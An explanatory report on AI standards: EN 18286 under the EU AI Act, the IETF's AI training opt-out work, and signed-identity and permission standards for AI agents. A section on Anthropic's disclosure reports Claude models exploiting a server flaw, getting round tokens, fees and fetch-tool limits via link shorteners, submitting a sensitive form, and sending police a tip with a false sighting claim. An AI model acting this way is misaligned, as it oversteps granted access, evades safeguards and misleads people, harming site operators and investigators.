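The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. The working group agreed unanimously on its text on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The standard does not seem to have used the new shortcut, since it went to a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

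Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen things a provider's quality management system must include. The standard addresses all of them, judging by the clause titles in the October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part. The table combines design and development, which Article 17 lists separately.

| Article 17 requires | Clause in the draft |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law | 4.4 |
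| Procedures for design and development | 8.3 |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| A choice of technical specifications | 4.4.3 |
| Data management | 8.5 |
| Risk management | 8.1 |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| Record-keeping | 4.5 |
| Management of resources and supplies | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| Assigned responsibilities | 5.3 |

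The draft defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO's general quality standard also considers what customers expect. The definition suits its legal purpose, but it makes the standard depend on terms in the Act that nobody has yet defined precisely, such as the requirement that a system's accuracy be "appropriate".

As under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider largely sets its own targets. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and relies on a technical solution it developed itself. The draft defines validation as checking that the requirements are adequate for the product's purpose, so an auditor could ask whether falls staged by healthy volunteers show much about falls among 85-year-olds. But if the company decides that detecting 90% of falls is enough, the clauses on the quality system contain no higher figure for the auditor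 to enforce.

### What a provider may presume

The legal basis for the presumption is slightly awkward. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described Article 40 of the Act as giving a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. The quality management system falls outside that range, in Article 17. However, the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for the "requirements or obligations" in both parts of the chapter, one of which contains Article 17, so the legislators evidently assumed that a standard could provide one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* likewise presents the standard as a way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17 in particular.

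A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore reasonably expect authorities to presume that its quality management system complies with Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article. The presumption does not extend to whether its product is accurate, robust or secure, or whether people can oversee it effectively. An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that the provider wrote good procedures and then ignored them.

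The draft lets a provider choose among four ways to show that a system meets Articles 9 to 15: listed harmonised standards, common specifications written by the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solutions. Since nobody has supplied the first two for these articles, a provider that follows EN 18286 today has to document a choice between the last two, and neither gives it a presumption. (Cybersecurity has a partial exception, because a product that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.)

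Following EN 18286 won't by itself exempt a manufacturer from outside assessment. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied listed standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for the AI system.

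### The other requested standards in December 2026

EN 18286 appears to have been the only requested standard in the Official Journal at the start of December 2026. The drafts on cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, 2026) and logging came out in July. In late 2025 the committee planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but it later gave each its own part.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known step | Source |
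|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft expected December 2025; still a draft in July 2026 | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft expected December 2025; still a draft in July 2026 | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft dated July 2026 | DIN |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Still a draft in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
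| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft published in German, 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project started August 2026 | DIN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project started August 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft dated July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still a draft in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The joint international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was further along than most of these. ISO scheduled a three-month ballot on it, starting on 18 November 2025.

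EN 18286 took exactly a year to get from an agreed text to the Official Journal. If the others take as long, the risk management standard could be listed around the middle of 2027, and those for logging and cybersecurity soon after. Standards for accuracy and robustness would need an agreed text almost immediately to be listed by 2 December 2027. Skipping the second vote could save several months, since nearly six months passed between the end of EN 18286's enquiry and its adoption. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on a single standard, which had unanimous support.

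The amended Act also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law. The European Parliament and Council want these to build on the listed AI standards, most of which don't exist yet.

### Did process become enforceable before performance?

The order of events suggests that Europe made good procedures enforceable before good performance. The only listed standard covers how a company is run, and the projects on accuracy and robustness started last.

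EN 18286 may simply have been ready before the other standards, and CEN-CENELEC calls it one of the "first building blocks". The draft has an annex on how it relates to the other harmonised standards, but the annex is only informative. The draft contains no normative references, so a provider can conform to it without following any other document. Even after an accuracy standard is listed, a provider will be able to follow EN 18286 and choose another way to show that its system is accurate.

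The split between process and performance explains only part of the order. The risk management standard is also largely about process, but it reached public enquiry about seven months after the quality standard and only about two months before the July drafts on logging and cybersecurity. A better explanation may be that the quality standard had more agreed text to start from. Many of its definitions come from ISO's shared template for management standards, and its annexes match its clauses to ISO's general quality standard and to ISO/IEC 42001. The accuracy group had no comparable template.

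For the uses in Annex III, the duties to have a quality management system and to reach appropriate accuracy are not enforceable until they start to apply in December 2027. If there is still no accuracy standard then, an inspector will be able to check a company's quality system against EN 18286 clause by clause, but will have to argue from the word "appropriate" about whether its product is accurate enough.

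The 2026 regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality duty with a simplified quality system, which was previously available only to the very smallest firms.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard could well provide these indirectly, because a company that has to monitor its product and report serious incidents may discover that the product misleads people. But the visible clauses of the draft contain no test for whether a product is misleading.

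### Common specifications

If the standards never arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, depart from it or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, but only if no listed standard covers the subject and none is expected within a reasonable time. That last condition may make it hard for the Commission to step in while the standards bodies keep promising delivery within the year.

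Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a listed standard, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission lists a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

This fallback would address some of the complaints about private rule-making, since a public authority would write the text and be accountable for it. After its 2025 review of the drafts, the Commission also believes it has the expertise to judge standards. But writing a standard is harder than reviewing one, and officials would have the same trouble as the committee in deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate.

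## Opting out of AI training: from robots.txt to the IETF's AI Preferences group, 2022 to 2026

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems had to wait for standards that nobody had written. For copyright in AI training, officials could point to an existing standard, robots.txt, which the IETF had published in 2022. It is an awkward fit because a website uses it to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, not to fetch certain pages, whereas authors and publishers mostly want a say in what happens to a page after it is fetched. An IETF working group called AI Preferences has been trying to write a signal for that since January 2025, but in October 2026 four large AI companies backed a different signal.

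### What robots.txt can express

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when a badly written crawler could overload a small server. Crawler operators followed it informally for 28 years. In September 2022, the IETF published it as RFC 9309, written by Koster and three Google engineers.

A site places a plain text file at a fixed address. The file lists crawlers by name and gives the paths that each may or may not fetch:

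```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /recipes/
Allow: /recipes/free/
```

The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. The page /recipes/free/soup matches both rules, and the longer match takes precedence, so a crawler may fetch it. It should not fetch /recipes/cake. Two programmers who apply the RFC will get the same answer, but a crawler can still ignore the rules, and the RFC warns that they are not a form of access control.

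The format also doesn't let site owners specify how a page may be used. After fetching a page, a company might list it in a search engine, add it to a training set or pass it to a chatbot that is answering someone's question. A site owner who wants to allow only the search listing has no way to state that in the file. Some companies partly work around this by giving their crawlers different names for different purposes. OpenAI, for example, collects pages for training with GPTBot and for search with OAI-SearchBot. Site owners then have to learn every company's crawler names and keep up with new ones.

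### A charter for "building blocks"

The working group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, promises "building blocks" for expressing preferences about how AI developers collect and process content. The group has to write a vocabulary of uses, a way to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. The charter puts four subjects out of scope:

- technical enforcement of preferences
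- protocols for authenticating or authorising crawlers
- registries of preferences
- "auditing and other transparency measures for AI training"

The fourth exclusion matters most for enforcement. Under the AI Preferences charter, the group will standardize how a site states its preferences, but it will not design a way to find out whether anyone respected them. By contrast, Certificate Transparency, the IETF's earlier design for website certificates, was useful mainly because outsiders could check the logs.

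### How EU law came to rely on robots.txt

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can opt out by reserving this use, but for online content they must do so in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

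Neither law names a format, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309, and any later version that the IETF shows to be feasible for AI developers and rights holders. They also commit to respect other suitable protocols that have been adopted by a standards body, or that are both widely used by rights holders and generally agreed on through an EU-level process. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

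The European Commission is preparing a list of these other protocols and opened a consultation on candidates in December 2025. The list should settle many arguments about format, since a publisher could choose a protocol from it instead of guessing what a court will accept.

Two German rulings show how unclear it is what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles large datasets of images and captions. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs. In the first ruling, in September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court found for LAION under an exception for scientific research. It also suggested, without having to decide the point, that ordinary language might count as machine-readable because modern software can understand it.

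Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and was stricter about the terms of use, which it did not accept as machine-readable with the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the download. On this reasoning, a sentence that was not a valid reservation in 2021 might be one in 2026, and nobody has said how well software must understand it. A line in robots.txt avoids this problem, so publishers have good reason to want one that accurately expresses their wishes.

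### The last call fails

Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the working group's vocabulary. According to Open Future (2025), the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus after a design meeting in July 2025. On 5 September they issued a "last call", a final request for objections before a document leaves a working group.

They received plenty. Chris Needham of the BBC, in a reply to the last call, raised three main problems (Needham (2025) also listed many smaller ones):

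- The broadest category covered all "automated processing", including uses that have nothing to do with AI.
- No category covered AI answers. When someone asks a chatbot a question, it often looks up web pages and writes its answer from them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. This can distort a news story and also keep readers away from the publisher's site.
- The search category was so broad that a search engine might use it to justify AI summaries with links. Publishers can't realistically refuse search, so they would have to permit the summaries too.

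Needham also thought that the Code's phrase "any subsequent version" was influencing the group, because participants feared that their drafts might create legal duties. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary of two meetings that November, records one participant's view that the Commission would probably treat an extension of robots.txt as binding. But Keller disputed that EU law made any of the group's work mandatory.

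The chairs told an October meeting in Zürich that the last call had failed and that many new participants had joined since the spring. In their November slides, IETF's *AI Preferences*, they moved the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 and said it was "currently unforeseeable" whether the group would meet the new deadline.

### Disputes over training, search and use

The editors responded by cutting categories, and by December 2025 *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had only two left, foundation model production and search. In March 2026 the chairs told the wider IETF that the group was trying to finish a "Minimum Viable Product", according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Even the shortened vocabulary raised three difficult questions.

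**What counts as training?** Almost any software that learns from data involves some training, including spam filters and tools that detect images of child abuse, which few publishers want to obstruct. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the group dropped the word "large" from its description of models because nobody could set a sensible threshold. Some participants worried about a narrow definition based on a model's purpose, because a company might train a model to sort documents and later use it to write them. A poll of the room favoured a broader definition, but by August Keller and Thomson had returned to one covering models that generate content.

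**What counts as search?** Search companies explained that they train models to produce their results, so a strict ban on training could remove a site from search. The group's answer lets search override the other categories. A site that allows search also allows a search engine to train a ranking model on its pages, provided the company uses the model only for search as the group defines it. Under that definition, results must link to the original page, and summaries don't count. In April, 75% of those polled voted to stop requiring excerpts to be "verbatim", so that a search engine could translate them or read them aloud.

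Publishers pressed for a category covering AI answers. In April they argued that crawling for such answers was replacing traditional search traffic, and that garbled results, such as "Frankenstein recipes" combined from several sites, could damage their reputations. Another participant replied that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. In September, Keller and Thomson (2026) added an "AI Use" category for material that a model takes as input but that the user didn't provide directly. The group hasn't settled whether pasting in a link counts as providing the page directly.

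The second deadline passed in August. The September version carries a notice in capitals that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

### A different signal from four companies

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much smaller proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The same day, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour it, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had begun to implement it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and aims to implement the signal "in the coming months" (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*).

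Kelley proposes using the robots.txt line that normally names a crawler to name a purpose instead. Existing software can read the result because the grammar of the file stays the same. A crawler that doesn't recognize the new name skips it, as it would skip the name of another company's crawler.

Alissa Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and used to chair the IETF, explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the proposal has no formal standing. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group had already adopted a similar mechanism of its own. But if the largest search and AI companies all read Kelley's signal, it may become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides.

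It might even gain legal weight that way, because the Code's commitment also covers protocols that no standards body has adopted, provided that rights holders use them widely and EU-level discussions produce agreement. Four companies cannot meet those conditions by themselves, but their support gives site owners a strong reason to add the signal.

Cooper mainly criticises the signal for covering only training. Google and Microsoft control nearly all of web search, and the working group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, so the companies could have offered a simple choice of "search: yes; AI training: no". Cooper also points out that the industry's attention has shifted to how models use web pages when answering questions. The companies standardised the training opt-out, on which the group was closest to agreement, but left out the opt-out that publishers were fighting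 hardest for.

Several people replied to the proposal on the working group's mailing list, including Cooper and Mark Nottingham, who chairs the group with Suresh Krishnan. Nottingham circulated issues for discussion before the group's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF archive shows that on 6 November he also polled members about another meeting in February 2027, so he evidently did not expect the group to finish in San Francisco.

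### One site's wishes in three formats

Suppose the owner of a recipe site wants to appear in search results but does not want AI companies to train on the recipes. With today's per-crawler rules, the file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

This reaches only the companies on the list. A start-up that launches a crawler next month can fetch everything until the owner learns its name. Under the working group's draft, the owner could address every crawler at once:

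```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

The first rule covers fetching, and the last line covers use. *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) quotes the group's companion draft, which calls this "a two-stage arrangement that distinguishes acquisition and usage". The owner has expressed no view on AI answers, so that preference is "unknown", and a company may choose its own default. The owner could refuse AI answers by adding "ai-use=n".

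If a page carries two conflicting statements, the more restrictive one applies. But if the owner writes "Train-AI=n" with capital letters, a crawler can't read the line and treats every preference in it as unknown. A company that takes "unknown" as permission would benefit from the typing error, much as websites once got cookies past Internet Explorer with faulty P3P policies.

With Kelley's signal, the owner writes a separate group:

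```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The owner could also add a line such as "Allow: /press/" to exempt part of the site. Search has no matching line, so the owner has to rely on the ordinary rules for crawlers.

| | Per-crawler rules | Working group's draft | Kelley's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses training by | Crawlers the owner names | Any company that adopts the draft | Participating companies |
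| Can state a wish about search | By naming search crawlers | Yes | No |
| Can state a wish about AI answers | Only where a company offers a control | Yes, provisionally | No |
| Effect of an existing block on all crawlers | Asks crawlers not to fetch | No preference about use | No preference about training |

The last row may surprise site owners because, under Kelley's draft, a rule for all crawlers does not match the new name. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, concludes that a site which blocks every crawler today has expressed no preference about training, since its owner has objected to the fetching of pages, not to any use of them. But an AI company could obtain the same pages from someone else's archive and correctly report that it found no training opt-out.

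The same line will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat it as a block on Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for that name. Google-Extended also controls whether Gemini, Google's chatbot, may base its answers on a site's pages, so refusing training could also remove a site from those answers. Microsoft will offer a separate setting for AI answers.

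### What a server log can prove

A web server usually records each visit in a log, with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. If the owner has barred GPTBot and the log shows GPTBot fetching a recipe, that is decent evidence of a breach. The name alone proves little, because any program can call itself GPTBot, but OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use and the owner can compare them. (Other IETF participants are working on stronger ways for crawlers to identify themselves.)

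A site's server log does not record how a page is used after it is fetched. Google-Extended, which sites can use to refuse training, is only a name in robots.txt, and Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers. If a site permits Googlebot but refuses training, its log will therefore show the same visits whether or not Google respects the refusal. The log also has no record of a developer who bought a copy of the site's pages without ever visiting it.

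This makes the new signals harder to police than the old rules. When a crawler is used only for training, its visible fetches show what the content is for. A statement about use expresses the owner's wish more accurately, but it isn't tied to a visible act. Keller and Thomson aim for categories that describe "concrete, observable outcomes", yet only the company that runs the training can readily observe it. According to the AI-generated summary, when participants asked in November 2025 how anyone would test compliance, the editor replied that operators were meant to check their own systems.

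Owners can look for evidence in the model instead. An owner could publish an invented sentence on a single page, wait for a new model, and ask it to complete the sentence with web access switched off. A correct answer would strongly suggest that the developer trained on the page or a copy of it, but a failure would prove very little, because models cannot repeat most of what they train on.

Timing is also a problem. A data company might copy a site in March, the owner add an opt-out in June, and an AI developer buy the data in September. In November 2026 a participant on the group's mailing list asked which party a reading of robots.txt binds, "and for how long". The answer probably depends more on the law and contracts than on the file.

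### Where the excluded subjects went

Other organisations have taken up the subjects that the charter excludes, though they have not solved all of them.

| Excluded subject | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Technical enforcement | Network companies such as Cloudflare, which can block crawlers for their customers |
| Crawler authentication | Other work at the IETF |
| Registries | The European Commission, which commissioned a feasibility study of a central register of opt-outs |
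| Auditing and transparency | The AI Act, regulators and courts |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission issued a template in July 2025. For web content, providers must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Providers must also describe how they respect opt-outs.

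This helps a large newspaper more than the owner of the recipe site. If a developer collected pages from 20 million domains, it would name 2 million of them, and a small site could easily be among the other 18 million. Even an owner whose domain is listed learns only that the developer used something from it. The summary doesn't identify the pages or show whether an opt-out was in place when the developer collected them.

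The Commission can ask model providers for more than the public sees, and a court may order a developer to disclose its training data in a lawsuit. But the developer holds the evidence about training, as Disney did when California investigated how it linked people's devices. An owner who suspects a breach has to persuade an authority to investigate, usually with little evidence.

### The case for a narrow charter

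The chairs argued in their slides for Zürich, *AI Preferences* (IETF, 2025), that site owners had almost no standard way to express preferences about AI, so "any improvement over the status quo is significant progress". They asked whether the group could deliver just the training preference. Nottingham told the March 2026 meeting that the group was not writing a legal framework.

This position makes sense for a body whose members live under different copyright laws. Libraries, researchers and makers of accessibility tools also had reason to welcome it, because a standard that enforced every refusal could have blocked legally protected uses. In December 2025 the draft still listed such uses as possible reasons to ignore a preference. Needham had asked the group to leave those judgements to policymakers, and the 2026 drafts no longer contain the list.

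Publishers' strongest objection is that a signal without a category for AI answers doesn't address the use that now takes readers away from them. A training-only signal suits companies that combine search with AI answers, since a publisher must still allow both or neither unless the company offers its own control. Excluding transparency also made the argument over wording worse. According to the November 2025 summary, one participant wanted a very broad category because publishers cannot see who is crawling their sites or why, which gives them good reason to refuse as much as possible.

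The narrow charter did not produce a quick result either. The group's members left enforcement to others but expected the EU to enforce whatever they wrote, so they argued over each definition as if it were law. Nottingham had warned that attaching a legal duty to an untried standard leads to such arguments. The four companies avoided the argument by choosing the least disputed category and announcing it themselves.

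## Standards for AI agents begin with identity and permission, 2024 to 2026

The AI Preferences group left other IETF participants to decide how crawlers should prove their identity. Identity matters even more for AI agents, because they can act on a website as well as read it. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps on someone's behalf, such as filling in a form, running code or making a payment.

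The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that helps someone choose a restaurant in Shenzhen and then asks a booking company's agent for a table. The chatbot needs some of the diner's credentials, and the diner may have to confirm a payment. The article describes little need for standards on how people talk to their own agents, but says that agents from different organisations would need them. It also describes a plan to identify the "building blocks" for a new working group.

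### Four interfaces

| Connection | Specification | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to tool | Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 | How a program lists its tools, and how an agent calls one and gets the result |
| Agent to agent | Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 | How agents describe their abilities and exchange tasks |
| Agent to website | The IETF's Web Bot Auth draft | How an agent signs its requests |
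| User to agent | OAuth, an older IETF standard, and newer proposals | How a person grants an agent limited permission |

With OAuth, a person signs in on a company's own page and approves certain kinds of access. The company then issues a token, a string that the agent presents with its requests. Personal Agent Protocol, one of the newer proposals, uses a hotel as an example. Any agent may search for rooms, but it can see a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in, and it needs the guest's approval to book. The proposal argues that companies today either block agents or let them do everything the user can do.

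### Progress at the standards bodies

MCP and A2A were developed outside the formal standards bodies, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, now oversees both. The IETF has made the most progress on signed requests. Its Web Bot Auth group, formed in October 2025, planned to send a specification for final approval in April 2026 but adopted its main draft only on 1 September.

In July 2026, participants at an IETF meeting in Vienna discussed forming a group on communication between agents. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent, record a show of hands of 154 to 51 for forming the group and 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 offered to implement the protocols. Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12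 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF declined the same week to charter a group on how agents find each other.

The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group was meeting in late 2025. Community groups can publish proposals but not formal W3C standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C's and the IETF's AI work than one might expect.

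NIST also works on agent protocols, but it favours voluntary, industry-led standards. In early 2026 it was editing an ISO/IEC data format for reporting AI incidents, and it planned a webinar on making agents' actions traceable.

### One signed request

Suppose a company at agents.example runs an agent that asks a restaurant's website for a table. Under the protocol that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose, the request might begin like this, with the long values shortened:

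```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: restaurant.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000300;
    keyid="q7Rt...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:bX9k...:
```

1. Beforehand, the company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its domain.
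2. The agent's software lists the parts of the request it wants to protect. Here they are the method (POST), the site's name, the path and the address of the keys. It adds a start time and an expiry time, in this case five minutes apart.
3. It signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The restaurant's server fetches the public keys from agents.example, or uses a saved copy, and picks the one that matches the key ID.
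5. The server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a protected part, the check fails.
6. The server decides what to do with the request and can record it:

```
2026-09-21 14:13:21  POST /bookings  agents.example  key=q7Rt...  valid
```

This log entry contains a name that the restaurant has verified, unlike an ordinary entry. The restaurant can group its entries by agent, set a limit for each agent or block any that misbehave.

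The entry is limited as evidence because the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where the agent puts the date and the number of guests. An agent can add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too, but the draft makes this optional. Meunier and Major reason that most automated requests only fetch pages, and that requiring a fingerprint would force agents to hold data in memory that they could otherwise send as they go. Without the fingerprint, the signature cannot settle a dispute in which the restaurant says the agent booked for twelve and the company says it booked for two.

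Signing the method and path is also optional. If a signature covers only the site's name and the address of the keys, anyone who copies it can reuse it for any request to that site until it expires.

The evidence also weakens with time. Companies replace their keys and remove the old ones, so a restaurant that wants to prove its case a year later must have saved the public key and the full signed request. This record may exist only on the restaurant's own server, whereas Certificate Transparency puts certificates in logs anyone can read.

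### Who acted, for whom and with what permission

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from agents.example signed the request. As Meunier and Major acknowledge, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also can't identify the diner, because the August version of the draft forbids tying a key to an individual, so that sites can't use keys to track people. All of this information has to come from other records.

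| Question | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The signature on the request | One key may serve thousands of copies of an agent |
| For whom? | The account that granted the OAuth token | Someone may have stolen the token |
| With what permission? | The kinds of access the token allows | A broad permission covers many acts the user never considered |
| What did the agent ask its tools to do? | MCP or A2A messages | Someone has to have kept them |

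Even if complete, these records would not show whether the agent acted wisely, honestly or as the user intended. Suppose the diner asked for a quiet dinner for two, and the agent booked a table beside the stage with a £50 deposit. The records would still show a valid signature, a token that allows bookings and the diner's approval. The IETF article raised the problem of "prompt fatigue", in which people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation from a hiring system has much the same problem.

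The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes a protocol that records people's approvals, overrides and handoffs so that others can replay and verify them. For example, such a record could prove that a diner approved a restaurant booking, but not that they noticed it required a deposit.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* four kinds of action that its Claude models should not have taken. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It withheld details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites, so any account of how a standard would have worked in these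 cases is partly guesswork.

| What Claude did | Would a signature have attributed it? | Would a permission standard have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The first request, if Claude's software signed it | Probably not, because the flaw let Claude run commands that nobody had permitted |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Yes, if signed | Only if the site or Anthropic required approval before an agent submits a form |
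| Got around a token or a fee to reach data | Yes, if signed | Perhaps, if the site tied each token to one agent's key |
| Used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its fetch tool | Yes, for the sites it reached, if signed | Probably, if the tool checked the final address and not just the short link |

The attribution column depends on the agent's software signing every request. An agent that can run code may be able to send a request through another program that has no key. Once the agent runs commands on someone else's server, its requests may appear to come from that server.

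In the last two rows, a restriction was already in place and Claude worked around it. A permission standard gives companies a common way to express what an agent may do, but each site and tool still has to enforce the limits properly. Stricter limits on Anthropic's side might have helped more than a standard. For example, if an agent's software lets it only read pages, the agent can't submit a form even when the website would accept it.

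The best argument for signed identity is a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a police department, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and left the form's name and contact fields blank. If the tip had been signed, the police could have rejected it automatically or contacted Anthropic the same day.

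A permission standard would have helped less here, because police forces usually want tips from anyone and don't ask people to sign in first. Neither standard deals with the main problem, which is that Claude falsely claimed to recall seeing someone in the area.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This was a much blunter measure than a permission standard.

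### Why start with identity

Nobody can block, sue or fine the company behind an agent without knowing which company it is. Identity is also easy to agree on, because any two sites that check the same signature against the same key get the same result, while competent assessors could disagree about whether an agent respected its user's intent. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, also says that site and bot operators both want protection against impersonation.

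The charter leaves out a vocabulary for describing bots' intent and any system for rating their reputation. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate. A site can measure the request rate, but it has to take the stated purpose largely on trust, as browsers did with P3P's privacy codes.

Signing is also voluntary. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, and an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. They warn in the August draft that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. Under this approach, the companies easiest to hold responsible are those already willing to identify themselves. The approach is still useful because the agents in Anthropic's cases belonged to a well-known company rather than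 a criminal.

Large websites and network companies could make signing hard to avoid by refusing unsigned bots, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. But an unsigned agent that uses an ordinary browser may pass for a person, and the charter excludes work on distinguishing agents from people. Refusing unsigned bots could also shut out small developers and archivists, and the charter requires the group to address effects on the web's openness.

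### Early choices and later records

Some participants in Vienna worried that the first agent protocols would leave out information that investigators will want later. Altanai Bisht objected that the proposed charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", and wanted the protocol to at least support audit signals that help applications detect misuse. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is worth building only if someone can still establish who was responsible for the agent. He asked which group would define an owner who can still be identified at that point. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the work would cover ownership for purposes of legal liability.

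The organisers expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is authorised to do, but Kathleen Moriarty noted in the meeting's chat that people had already found OAuth a poor fit for agents. When several groups specify one building block each, each can reasonably assume that another group is responsible for the missing record.

Dull technical choices can have the same effect. According to one participant, the next version of MCP removes the identifier that links the messages of a session. An investigator reconstructing what an agent did would then need another way to group its calls. A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work towards the same objective, so a booking might be easier to follow through four A2A agents than through four MCP tools.

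Developers can add fields to the protocol later, and a law could require operators to keep logs whatever the protocol contains. The international logging standard that SC 42 is preparing may help with the format. But one company's log is of limited use if nothing in it matches other companies' logs, and a shared identifier is hard to add once thousands of companies have built their software without one.

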